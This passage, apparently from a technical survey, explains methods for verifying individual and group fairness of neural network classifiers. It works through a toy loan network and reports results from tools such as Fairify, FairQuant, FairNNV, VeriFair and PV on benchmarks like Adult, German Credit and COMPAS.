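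A network can look fair by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so Khedr and Shoukry track the share of people who receive a positive prediction. Some of the results fit this concern. On the stricter version of the rule, fair training raised the certified share for Law School from 6.87% to 51.87%, but accuracy fell from 87.60% to 79.92% and the share of people with a positive prediction fell from 21.51% to 9.10%. On German Credit, 95.06% of the parts were certified with λ = 0.01, and accuracy was 73%. With λ = 0.05, all of them were certified, but accuracy fell to 66.33%.

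### Fairify: smaller boxes and smaller networks

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) checks networks that others have already trained. It uses Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. The formula describes two people who differ only in the protected attribute and whose scores have opposite signs, so any solution is an unfair pair.

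Giving Z3 the whole problem at once hardly ever worked. With 30 hours for each of 25 networks, it settled only one. Fairify therefore breaks the problem down:

1. It splits the possible inputs into boxes: 510 for a dataset on bank marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult.
2. In each box, it removes the units that can never be active there. It finds some by bound propagation and others by asking Z3 about one unit at a time. Inside the box, the smaller network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.
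3. If Z3 has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify also removes units that stayed inactive on 1,000 simulated inputs and whose values were small compared with those of other units. Z3 then gets another 100 seconds.

The third step can change the network, because a unit that stayed inactive in the simulation might be active for another input. A proof then covers only the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that the developer deploy the reduced network instead of the original, and they measured no loss of accuracy. Fairify needed this step in about 14% of cases, and the step produced an answer in about 19% of those.

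The 25 networks had between 10 and 318 units, and many came from Kaggle, a website where people share data and models. Fairify settled 19 of them within 30 minutes each. With an hour each and smaller boxes, it settled three of the remaining six. All 22 answers were counterexamples, so Fairify did not prove any network fair, as Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*.

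To prove a network fair, a verifier must show that every box is fair, because one unfair pair in any box refutes fairness. Fairify settled all 510 boxes for one bank marketing network and proved 354 of them fair. For the Adult networks, it never got through more than 5% of the boxes in 30 minutes.

Other tools also find unfair pairs more easily than they rule them out. Huang and colleagues follow paths through a network one at a time, using an SMT solver to find an input that leads down a new path. Starting from 1,500 sample people per network, they found unfair pairs in 23 of the same 25 networks, including five where Fairify had found none, but missed them in one network where Fairify had succeeded. They then took five German Credit networks and set the weights on the protected attribute to zero, which guarantees fairness. Given 30 minutes per network, their product-network tool, PyFair,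 proved only two of the five fair, one of them two seconds before the limit. A method that tracks differences between the copies should prove all five fair immediately, because the copies are identical from the first hidden layer onwards.

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) uses MILP instead of SMT, and found more unfair pairs in less time than Fairify in over 80% of cases. It also certifies two bank marketing networks, BM4 and BM7, as fair, although both Fairify and Huang and colleagues had found unfair pairs in networks with those labels. The tools may have allowed different inputs or treated the protected attribute differently, in which case both results could be correct.

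### People who could not exist

A verifier considers every combination of features in the stated ranges, including some that no real person could have. For one network trained on the Adult dataset, Fairify took 21 seconds to find two 89-year-olds who worked 59 hours a week, differed only in race, and received different decisions. Such people are unusual but possible. However, the search also let two education features, one a category and the other a number, vary independently, so it could have returned someone whose education values contradicted each other. A developer could reasonably object that a network does not discriminate if it treats only impossible people unfairly.

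Researchers usually rule out invalid records by adding preconditions called domain constraints. Huang and colleagues list the basic ones: numerical features need limits, whole-number features must take whole values, and a person must belong to exactly one category of each categorical feature. Both records in the pair must satisfy these constraints. Biswas and Rajan also let users restrict verification to a particular population, such as salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week.

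These constraints remove false alarms, but they can also remove comparisons that matter. Suppose the bank's records contain nobody with a = 1 and an income above 0.4, and the bank adds a constraint that excludes such applicants. Every valid pair then has an income of at most 0.4, where both copies of the network output a refusal, so a verifier certifies the loan network as fair. The certificate would not cover a new applicant with a = 1 and an income of 0.5, who would get a loan that the bank would refuse to an otherwise identical applicant with a = 0.

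Another way to avoid impossible people is to start from real records and check only the neighbourhood of each one. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds such checks to a general-purpose safety verifier, which reports the proportion of inputs it can certify. But local checks can miss a great deal. Khedr and Shoukry trained several networks on Adult with a penalty for unfairness near the training records, then checked them locally and globally. With tolerances of 0.03 and 0.07, they certified 100% locally but only 65.98% and 57.39% globally. The remaining unfair pairs were far from the training data. Some may describe impossible people, but others may describe real people missing from the data.

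### Decisions near the boundary

Even among realistic people, a strict fairness rule is easy to break. Suppose the bank reduces the weight on the attribute in the loan network from 0.4 to 0.001. The attribute now has almost no influence, but an applicant with an income of 0.6498 is still approved if a = 1 and refused if a = 0. Almost any influence will change some decision near the approval boundary, which helps explain why Fairify found so many violations and no fair networks. A counterexample alone does not show whether the attribute changes the decision for many people or hardly anyone.

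Tolerances on numerical features make the rule even harder to satisfy. Small steps within the tolerance add up, so a network that satisfies the rule everywhere can never change its decision, as with global robustness. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to CertiFair and Fairify in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. Splitting the inputs by categorical features lets decisions differ between the parts, but not within them. Under the stricter rule, the network produced by CertiFair's fair training was certified on 100% of the parts for Adult. If the numerical features vary continuously, that network's decisions cannot depend on any numerical feature with a tolerance, except through differences between the parts.

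Athavale and colleagues propose requiring agreement only when the network is confident. Their networks end in a softmax layer, which converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the confidence is the largest of these. For a threshold κ, the rule is

for every two similar people p and q, if the confidence for p is above κ, then D(p) = D(q).

For fairness, p and q are "similar" if they differ in the protected attribute and nearly match on everything else. The rule permits different decisions for p and q near the boundary, as long as neither decision has high confidence.

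They check the rule with a product network and Marabou, a verifier based on the simplex method. Marabou cannot handle the exponentials in softmax, so they approximate the function with 35 straight segments and correct for the error. The error is negligible with two classes but can reach about 0.17 with three, and it grows with the number of classes.

The networks had up to 50 units. For German Credit, Athavale and colleagues proved fairness at κ = 0.5 in 10 seconds for gender and 11 seconds for age. With two classes, the winning class has a probability of at least 0.5, so these are full proofs of global fairness, covering every decision except exact ties. Fairify never achieved such a proof, though the networks differed.

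The COMPAS network, which has three classes, did much worse. With gender as the protected attribute, the verifier found unfair pairs at every confidence level. With ethnicity, it found them at κ = 0.5 and κ = 0.99, and it took almost three hours to prove fairness at κ = 0.999. When the researchers ran one of the unfair pairs through the network, the network's actual confidence was 0.969. For ethnicity, the network is therefore fair at confidence thresholds above 0.999 and unfair at thresholds below 0.969, and the approximation is too coarse to settle the range in between.

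The threshold has a serious drawback, because it exempts decisions about borderline applicants, for whom a protected attribute is most likely to decide the outcome. Suppose the bank turns a loan score s into an approval probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At an income of 0.5, the network refuses the applicant with a = 0 at 57% confidence and approves the one with a = 1 at 52%. No decision in any unfair pair reaches 60%, so the loan network passes at κ = 0.6, even though it still refuses one applicant in each of these pairs because of the protected attribute.

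If the threshold is high enough, a network can also be certified without the rule covering any decision. The highest possible loan score is 1.1, which gives a confidence of 75%, so this happens at κ = 0.8. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass this way, but they argue that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that reducing the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is a separate research problem.

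Kresse and colleagues rule out the empty case by checking that at least one possible input exceeds any threshold at which they find a network fair. Athavale and colleagues had not checked this. Kresse and colleagues use networks made of logic gates instead of ReLUs and group numerical features into at most 20 ranges, so that a solver for true-or-false formulas can check two copies of a network exactly. For gender and ethnicity, they searched for the lowest threshold at which each network is fair. They found it within eight hours for every network except most of the German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. They could not reproduce the speed that Athavale and colleagues reported for the earlier method, which was under a minute for most queries. Some of those queries took several minutes when Kresse and colleagues ran them.

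## Measuring how much of the input space is certified fair

A verifier that only answers yes or no is of little use to a developer when almost every network breaks a fairness rule somewhere. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) found unfair pairs in all 32 networks it examined. In one German Credit network, these pairs could affect at most 0.2% of the possible inputs. In one Adult network, Kim and colleagues could rule them out for only 19%. A yes-or-no verifier gives the same answer for both. When the team joined two copies of a network and ran α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, it found a counterexample within seconds but didn't measure how much of the input space was affected.

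A verifier can instead divide the possible inputs into boxes, try to prove each box fair or unfair, and report the percentage of the input space it has certified as fair.

### Ten boxes for the loan network

Suppose the bank divides incomes into ten ranges of equal width. Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end, except that the last one also includes 1. For each range, the verifier bounds the score twice, once with a = 0 and once with a = 1. If both groups are certain to get the same decision, the range is fair. If they are certain to get opposite decisions, it is unfair. Otherwise it is undecided.

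| Income | Decision if a = 0 | Decision if a = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 (four boxes) | Refuse | Refuse | Fair |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Refuse | Either | Undecided |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Refuse | Approve | Unfair |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Either | Approve | Undecided |
| 0.7 to 1 (three boxes) | Approve | Approve | Fair |

The bank now has a proof that the attribute makes no difference for at least 70% of the income range and changes the decision for at least 10%. The remaining 20% is undecided. The true figures are 80% and 20%, because the attribute changes the decision for incomes from 0.45 to 0.65.

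Cutting the two undecided boxes in half leaves nothing undecided and gives exactly 80% fair and 20% unfair, but only because the midpoints happen to be the two approval thresholds. A more typical approach starts with the whole income range and repeatedly halves every undecided piece. After two rounds, 50% is certified fair and the rest is undecided. After five, 78.1% is fair, 15.6% is unfair and 6.3% is undecided. Each further round halves the undecided part but never removes it, because no cut lands exactly on 0.45 or 0.65.

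Real applicants have more than one feature, so refinement takes much more computation. Halving the range of each of 20 features once produces about a million boxes.

### Libra: working back from the decision

Urban and colleagues built their tool, Libra, to find the edges of an unfair region exactly. It works in two passes.

The forward pass splits the input space into boxes and uses abstract interpretation to find which ReLUs are always active or always inactive in each. If everyone in a box gets the same decision, the box is fair. If the number of undecided ReLUs is within a limit set by the user, Libra keeps the box for the backward pass. Otherwise it splits the box again, unless the box has reached a minimum size, in which case Libra sets it aside as unresolved. Libra then groups the boxes it kept by their pattern of active, inactive and undecided ReLUs, so that it can run one backward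 analysis for each group.

The backward pass starts from each possible decision and works back through the layers to find the inputs that lead to it. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the network is linear, so these inputs form polytopes. Libra then drops the protected attribute from the description of each polytope. If the regions for two decisions overlap, people in the overlap get one decision or the other depending on the protected attribute.

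In the loan example, the approval region for the box of incomes from 0.4 to 0.5 contains applicants with a = 1 and an income of at least 0.45. The refusal region contains everyone with a = 0 and those with a = 1 and an income below 0.45. If a is ignored, the two regions overlap from 0.45 to 0.5. This overlap is exactly the unfair half of the box, so the box doesn't need to be split further.

Libra can analyse the groups on separate processors, since they don't depend on one another. Even on multiple processors, though, a network with 20 hidden units takes several hours because the forward pass requires so much computation, according to Kim and colleagues. Later versions of Libra can combine several kinds of bounds in the forward pass and search for the best settings automatically.

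### FairQuant: cheap bounds and repeated halving

FairQuant trades exact edges for speed. Like the ten-box example, it bounds the score separately for each group and halves the boxes it cannot settle, but it adds two improvements.

FairQuant uses symbolic intervals, in which the bounds on each neuron are linear expressions in the inputs. This preserves some of the dependencies between neurons. To choose which feature's range to halve, FairQuant multiplies the width of each range by the most that a one-unit change in the feature could change the output, and picks the feature with the largest product. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small hiring network. Interview scores span 4 points, and each point can change the output by up to 0.6, which gives 2.4. Experience spans 5 years, and each year can change the output by up to 0.24, which gives 1.2. FairQuant therefore halves the range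 of interview scores.

The method stops splitting a box after 20 halvings, when the box covers about a millionth of the input space. From the fifteenth halving on, it also tests up to ten random pairs in each undecided box. If any pair is unfair, it counts a counterexample and leaves the whole box undecided.

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on the 25 networks that Biswas and Rajan used for Fairify. They added seven networks of their own for COMPAS, the largest of which has 10,000 hidden units.

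| Dataset (protected attribute) | Networks | Certified fair | Proved unfair | Undecided | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing (age) | 8 | 84–96% | 0% | 4–16% | 0.4–71 seconds |
| German Credit (age) | 5 | 33–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67% | 0.3–32 seconds |
| Adult (gender) | 12 | 19–91% | 0% | 9–81% | 0.9 seconds–8 minutes |
| COMPAS (race) | 7 | 97–98% | 2–3% | 0% | 0.01–101 seconds |

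FairQuant is a large improvement on Fairify. For one German Credit network, Fairify took 8 minutes to find an unfair pair in 194 of its 201 boxes and certify six others, about 3% of the input space. FairQuant certified 58% of the input space in 7 seconds.

The COMPAS results are the most informative because they leave none of the input space undecided. The 10,000-unit network was unfair on 2.4% of it. COMPAS has only six input features, so 20 halvings average more than three per feature, compared with one per feature for German Credit, which has 20 features.

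FairQuant found thousands of unfair pairs in most of the bank marketing and Adult networks but could not prove any sizeable region unfair, which is why the table has zeros. The Adult network with 19% certified could be fair on anywhere from 19% to nearly all of its inputs. A network certified at 60% is therefore not necessarily fairer than one certified at 30%. Kim and colleagues attribute the large undecided shares to the limits on splitting and expect deeper refinement to reduce them.

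Bounding the two groups separately also causes some of the gap, because this method cannot determine whether a box is fair when an approval threshold lies inside it. The ten-box method certifies only 90% of the range even for the loan network without the attribute.

### FairNNV: certificates around individual people

*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with real records. The method takes a sample of people from a dataset, flips each person's protected attribute, and checks whether the decision stays the same. A stricter version also lets the person's numerical features vary by up to ε. VeriVITAL, the research group that maintains the tool, defines the Verified Fairness score in its documentation, *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, as the share of sampled people for whom the method proves fairness. The method is now part of NNV3, the general-purpose verifier.

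FairNNV represents the inputs around a person as a star set. As Tumlin and colleagues define it, a star set has a centre c, directions v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the multipliers α₁ to αₘ. It contains every point

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose multipliers satisfy the constraints. A zonotope is the special case in which each multiplier simply ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a loan applicant has x = 0.7 and a = 0, and income can vary by up to 0.04 either way. Flipping a to 1 puts the centre at (0.7, 1), and the only direction is (0.04, 0), with α between −1 and 1. The hidden unit's input is 0.8 + 0.08α, which is always positive, so the score is 0.5 + 0.08α. The score is at least 0.42, so the bank still approves the loan and the applicant is certified.

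The bank approves an applicant with x = 0.5 and a = 1. After the flip, the hidden unit's input is 0.08α, which can be positive or negative. The exact method splits the star set into two, one with α ≥ 0 and one with α ≤ 0, and follows each separately. Both lead to refusals, so this applicant fails the fairness check. Every undecided ReLU can double the number of star sets, so the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the network. FairNNV can also use approximate star sets, which are faster but may not determine whether an applicant passes or fails.

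Tumlin and colleagues tested two networks on the Adult dataset. The small one has hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and the medium one has a single layer of 50.

| ε for other features | Small: certified | Small: time per person | Medium: certified | Medium: time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (attribute flip only) | 89% | 0.78 s | 87% | 0.72 s |
| 0.03 | 81% | 1.40 s | 82% | 10.10 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 s | 71% | 21.75 s |
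| 0.07 | 50% | 3.41 s | 50% | 39.73 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 s | 27% | 98.70 s |

In the first row, a two-valued attribute flips and nothing else changes, so running the network on the one other input is enough to check fairness. Star sets become useful in the rows below, where each certificate covers infinitely many inputs.

Those rows are harder to interpret as measures of fairness because they also depend on robustness. In the loan network without the attribute, an applicant with an income of 0.66 fails at ε = 0.03 because a slightly poorer applicant would be refused. Much of the fall to 22% and 27% could come from applicants near the approval boundary. Repeating the check without flipping the attribute would show how much.

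The same problem affects a result about adversarial debiasing, a training method in which a second network tries to guess the protected attribute from the first network's predictions, and the first learns to prevent it. VeriVITAL reports that debiasing improved group measures such as disparate impact, but that the debiased networks generally had lower Verified Fairness scores than the originals. It suggests that debiasing may work on the observed data without generalising to other inputs, but acknowledges that the cause needs further investigation. However, group fairness does not imply individual fairness, and debiasing may also have moved more people close to the boundary.

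### What the percentages count

Libra and FairQuant report a share of volume, which treats every combination of feature values as equally likely. For German Credit, Kim and colleagues count more than 435 trillion such combinations, while the dataset contains 1,000 people. Nearly all of the certified volume therefore represents people who are not in the data, many of whom could not exist. CertiFair reports a percentage of category combinations, so a combination that describes nobody counts as much as one that describes thousands of people. FairNNV instead reports a share of a dataset or of a sample from it.

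None of these is the share of real people whom a network will treat fairly. Suppose 60 of the bank's last 100 applicants had incomes from 0.45 up to 0.65, the range where the loan network is unfair. Then the network is fair on 80% of the volume but only 40% of this dataset. If next year's applicants are richer and only a tenth of them fall in that range, the same network will treat 90% of them fairly.

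A dataset share can estimate the share of real people if the records are a random sample of the people the network will serve. Even then, a score of 88% from 100 records has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The Adult dataset dates from 1996, so its records are unlikely to be a random sample of today's applicants. A volume share has no sampling error and covers people who are missing from the data, but using it to estimate how many people are affected requires a population model. Kim and colleagues note that FairQuant could weight its boxes by such a model instead of by their size.

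### How severe a violation is

All these percentages count every violation equally. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* measures severity by trying every value of the protected attributes for one person and counting the clearly different scores. A network is k-discriminant if some person gets k such scores. The experiments use steps of 0.05 on a score scale from 0 to 1, so the highest possible k is 20.

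Suppose the loan network's attribute can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. At an income of 0.6, the five scores are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so k = 5.

The study's tool, HyFair, first uses a MILP to look for two scores that differ by more than 0.05. If there are none, the network passes. Proving that k never exceeds some larger number would require another copy of the network for each additional score, so HyFair switches to a random search that starts from the unfair pairs and runs for four hours. The largest k it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case.

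The highest k the search found was 17 to 20 on the 12 Adult networks, and 6 to 9 on the six bank marketing networks that had not passed the first step. These maximums were rare. On one Adult network, an average run found 2,245 unfair cases, of which about four reached the maximum of 19. Retraining this network on unfair examples reduced the number of unfair cases to 1,244 and the average k from 14 to 4.8, but the maximum rose to 20.

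Counting scores is a crude measure of harm. In the five-group loan network, an income of 0.4 gives k = 3, although the bank refuses all five applicants. Two groups with approval probabilities of 5% and 95% give only k = 2, while five groups spread between 40% and 64% can give k = 5.

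## Verifying group fairness over a population

FairQuant's percentages weight every combination of feature values equally. Group fairness depends on who applies, so verifying it also requires a population model, a probability distribution over the applicants.

Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. The loan network approves 35% of group 0 and 55% of group 1, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.64. A common test requires a ratio of at least 0.8, so the network fails. Now suppose incomes in group 0 are spread evenly from 0.3 to 1 instead. The network approves 50% of group 0, and the ratio rises to 0.91. The network now passes the test, although it has not changed and still fails dependency fairness.

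### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. The guidelines cover employment, so applying the rule to loans is an analogy.

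Federal enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the legal doctrine behind the rule. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which an executive order cannot repeal.

Verifiers usually divide the disadvantaged group's rate by the advantaged group's rate, and the user has to say which group is which. If the bank named group 1 as disadvantaged, the loan network's ratio in the first population would be 55/35, or 1.57, and the network would pass. The guidelines avoid this by always comparing each group's rate with the highest rate.

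### FairSquare: approval rates as volumes

Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues published the verifier FairSquare in 2017. Its forerunner, *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), explains the idea with a short hiring program, and *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) gives the general method:

1. Write the population model as a program that generates a random person, and the decision rule as a second program.
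2. Translate both into a logical formula. The people who get a favourable decision form a region in the space of possible features.
3. Compute the volume of that region, giving more weight to the parts where more people are. This weighted volume is a probability.
4. Compute it for each group and compare the results.

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives a numerical version of the hiring program. The employer makes an offer if the candidate's college ranks in the top five or the candidate has more than five years of experience. College rank follows a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10. Experience has a mean of 15 years for men and 10 for women, with a standard deviation of 5 for both.

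The probability of getting no offer is easier to compute here, because the candidates who get none form a single box, with rank above 5 and at most five years of experience. For women, the two conditions have probabilities of 97.7% and 15.9%, so the box has a probability of 15.5% and the offer rate is 84.5%. For men, the offer rate is 97.8%. The ratio is 0.86, which passes with a threshold of 0.8 and would fail with one of 0.9. The program never uses the candidate's sex, and the whole gap comes from experience.

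Regions are rarely this simple. Computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a problem like 3-SAT. FairSquare therefore uses an SMT solver to fill the region with boxes, whose probabilities are easy to compute. Boxes inside the region give a lower bound on the probability, and boxes outside it give an upper bound. FairSquare keeps adding boxes until the bounds show which side of the threshold the ratio is on. The answer is certain, but the method is slow. The largest neural networks in FairSquare's benchmark have two hidden units, and on some of them it does not finish within a 15-minute limit.

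*Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) computes the ratio itself, while FairSquare returns only a yes or no. In the paper's example, a decision program failed at a threshold of 0.9 but passed after the researchers made it less sensitive to a feature that the protected attribute directly influenced. They estimated the volumes by random sampling, using a tool that does not guarantee a bound on its relative error, so this result is weaker than a FairSquare proof.

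Justicia, which Bishwamittra Ghosh, Debabrota Basu and Kuldeep Meel introduced in 2021, uses stochastic satisfiability, in which some of the true-or-false variables are random and the solver chooses the others to make the formula as likely as possible to be true. Justicia treats the unprotected features as random and has the solver choose the protected attributes. For the loan network and the first population, the solver would find that group 1 has the highest approval rate, 55%, and a second search would find that group 0 has the lowest, 35%. The user doesn't have to name the disadvantaged group, and the search can cover combinations of attributes such as race, sex and age. But the classifier has to be expressible as a compact logical formula, which suits decision trees and simple linear classifiers better than ReLU networks.

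### VeriFair: sampling until the answer is clear

VeriFair, a tool by Bastani and colleagues, draws random people from the population model, runs the network on them and counts the approvals instead of computing volumes. It doesn't use the network's internal structure, so its running time depends only on how long the network and the population model take to run.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, but it applies to a sample size fixed in advance. VeriFair cannot fix the size, because it doesn't know how close the ratio is to the threshold. If it applied the inequality after every new sample and stopped at the first clear answer, each check would be another chance to be wrong. It therefore uses an adaptive inequality, which stays valid however often the tool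 checks. After n samples from a group, the true rate is within

ε = √[(0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) × ln(24/δ)) / n]

of the sample rate, except with probability δ. VeriFair divides the total allowed probability of error, Δ, between the two groups, so δ = Δ/2.

For the loan network with incomes spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, VeriFair can reject fairness once even the most favourable rates give a ratio below 0.8:

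(0.35 + ε) / (0.55 − ε) < 0.8.

This requires ε to be below 0.05. With Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair needs about 7,000 simulated applicants per group, assuming the sample rates match the true ones. About 4,900 would be enough under Hoeffding's inequality, but only if the bank had known that number beforehand. In the second population, the ratio of 0.91 is closer to the threshold, so VeriFair needs about 20,000 applicants per group.

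VeriFair was faster than FairSquare on 30 of FairSquare's 39 benchmark problems. It finished every problem within 200 seconds, while FairSquare ran out of time on four. FairSquare was often faster on the simplest problems. For one decision tree, FairSquare took 4 seconds and VeriFair took 120, although rewriting the tree and its population model in C++ cut VeriFair's time to 0.4 seconds.

Bastani and colleagues also tested a network that recognises sketches of dogs, which has about 16 million parameters when combined with its population model. They checked whether the network recognises dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as dogs drawn inside it. With Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair took about ten minutes to determine that it does not. The actual ratio is about 0.59. The sketches came from two generative networks, one trained on American drawings and one on foreign drawings, so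 the guarantee applies to real sketches only as far as the generators imitate them well.

In the same experiment, VeriFair was slow when the actual ratio was close to the required threshold. It took 84 hours when the threshold was lowered to 0.60, and at 0.59 it had not produced an answer after 96 hours. If the ratio exactly equals the threshold, VeriFair cannot reach an answer however many samples it draws, and FairSquare cannot reach one either. VeriFair also works poorly for very small groups, because it samples people from the whole population and discards those outside the group.

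Sampling works for group fairness because a rare kind of applicant has little effect on an approval rate. Bastani and colleagues note that sampling cannot verify robustness. A single bad input violates a robustness property, and random samples could easily miss it.

### Learned Markov chains

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) also uses sampling, but turns the samples into a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. It limits the difference between the groups' rates, for example to 10 percentage points, instead of the ratio.

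For the loan network, the chain could have a start state, one state for each group, and the outcomes "approve" and "refuse". The method runs applicants through the network, records the path each one takes, and estimates the probability of each move from the share of applicants who make it. A model checker, a program that computes the probability of reaching one state from another, then finds each group's approval rate. In the first population the rates would be close to 35% and 55%, so the network would fail a 10-point limit on the difference between groups.

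With only these states, the chain amounts to counting approvals in each group. Its advantage over counting is that a developer can add states for other features or for hidden units, which can help locate the source of unfairness. The method also works for recurrent networks, which process sequences of any length. Sun and colleagues report that it determined whether each network they tested was fair, and that a German Credit network failed by a wide margin.

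The guarantee is that, with high probability, every estimated probability is within a chosen margin of the true one. For a census income network, Sun and colleagues set the margin to 0.005 with 95% confidence and used about 2,850 samples, which seems too few. If half of those came from each group and a group's true rate were 20%, the typical sampling error would be about 0.01, twice the margin. That many samples would be enough only if the rates were very close to 0% or 100%.

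The method also samples inputs uniformly by default. Unless the user supplies a real distribution, the resulting rates, like FairQuant's percentages, describe feature combinations rather than real applicants.

### Branch and bound with probabilities

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, return to certain answers and replace FairSquare's SMT solver with the bound propagation used in safety verification. They call their tool PV. To find the probability that an applicant is approved, PV works as follows:

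1. Start with one box that contains every possible applicant. The probability of approval is between 0 and 1.
2. Select the boxes that contain the most probability and bound the network's output on each.
3. If the network approves everyone in a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If it refuses everyone, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
4. Split the undecided boxes and repeat.

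PV runs this procedure in parallel for each probability in the fairness ratio. After each round, it calculates the lowest and highest ratios that the current bounds allow and stops when both are on the same side of the threshold.

The table shows a simplified version for the loan network, with incomes spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Each round halves every undecided range of incomes.

| Round | Approval rate, a = 0 | Approval rate, a = 1 | Ratio |
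|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–50% | 50–100% | 0–1 |
| 2 | 25–50% | 50–75% | 0.33–1 |
| 3 | 25–37.5% | 50–62.5% | 0.40–0.75 |

After three rounds, PV has proved that the ratio is below 0.8, so the network is unfair by this test. PV did not need to compute the exact ratio, which is 0.64. In the second population, only the probabilities of the boxes change, and the network's decision in each box stays the same. After five rounds, PV has proved that the ratio is at least 0.87, so the network passes.

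Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound. It is also complete with suitable rules for choosing and splitting boxes, except in borderline cases such as a ratio exactly at the threshold. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and the program does not correct for rounding errors. PV needs a population model that gives the probability of any box directly. Many models do, including Bayesian networks, which describe how each feature's distribution depends on certain other features.

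On an extended set of FairSquare's neural network problems, PV solved all 18, while FairSquare ran out of time on four. On the problems that both solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 for FairSquare.

PV can also measure how often a network breaks a safety rule. For one of the ACAS Xu networks that violate the rule about distant, slow intruders, PV proved within an hour that between 1.12% and 1.75% of the inputs covered by the rule violate it. An exact method needed almost nine hours on faster hardware to find the true figure, 1.43%. A sampling method took about a minute to show, with 99.9% confidence, that the figure was at most 3.61%. After ten seconds, PV had proved that it was at most 2.92%. This was one of PV's better results, since it found a tighter limit in less time than the sampling method for only 13 of the 36 networks.

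### MiniACSIncome

FairSquare's networks had become too easy to verify, so Boetius and colleagues built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome. It uses 2018 US census data on about 100,000 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The verifier checks whether the rates of positive predictions for women and men are close enough. The benchmark has eight versions, each with one more input than the last. The table gives PV's results for networks with ten hidden units.

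| Inputs | Input added | Possible combinations | Time | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sex | 2 | 16 s | No |
| 2 | Class of work | 16 | 41 s | No |
| 3 | Education | 382 | 121 s | No |
| 4 | Weekly hours | 38,000 | 219 s | No |
| 5 | Marital status | 190,000 | 367 s | No |
| 6 | Race | 1.7 million | 675 s | No |
| 7 | Household relationship | 31 million | 1,314 s | No |
| 8 | Age | 2.4 billion | Over 1 hour | Unknown |

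The inputs take a limited number of values, so a program could also run the network on every combination and add up the probabilities. This was faster than PV for up to three inputs and slower for four or more. PV's running time roughly doubled with each of the last few inputs added, until it exceeded the time limit at eight. Real credit models can have many more inputs, and even German Credit has 20.

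Network size mattered much less. With four inputs, PV took about as long for networks with up to 10,000 hidden units as for those with ten. This may not hold in general. The larger networks were no more accurate, and Boetius and colleagues suggest that the boundary between their positive and negative predictions may have been no more complicated.

Networks with similar accuracy differed in fairness. Of ten networks with a single layer of 1,000 to 10,000 units, the ones with 2,000 and 3,000 units passed and the other eight failed, although all ten were 74% or 75% accurate. Vidal and Ferry discuss this pattern as the Rashomon effect, in which many different models often fit the same data about equally well. A developer can use a verifier to choose a fair model from among them with little loss of accuracy.

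Later work changes how the verifier splits the problem. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits on hidden units instead of inputs, as many of the fastest safety verifiers do. Boetius and colleagues had thought this promising but difficult, because the resulting regions are no longer boxes and their probabilities take a lot of computation. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then builds regions around it. Its tests include ACAS Xu and a controller for landing a rocket.

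The main methods differ in what they guarantee and in what limits them:

| Method | Guarantee, for the given population | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | Certain | Very small networks |
| Justicia | Certain | Needs a compact logical formula |
| VeriFair | Wrong with probability at most Δ | Ratios near the threshold, rare groups |
| Learned Markov chain | Rates within a margin, with high probability | Number of samples |
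| PV | Certain, apart from rounding errors | Number of inputs |

### When the population model is wrong

An error in the population model can matter far more than the difference between a certain answer and one with Δ = 10⁻¹⁰. FairSquare's benchmark models age with a normal distribution, which allows negative ages. PV certified all 18 cases as fair under the benchmark's distributions. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the features to realistic ranges and reran PV, three verdicts changed from fair to unfair, and a fourth case ran out of time. VeriFair had also found two of those three cases fair. Both tools' earlier verdicts were correct for the original distributions.

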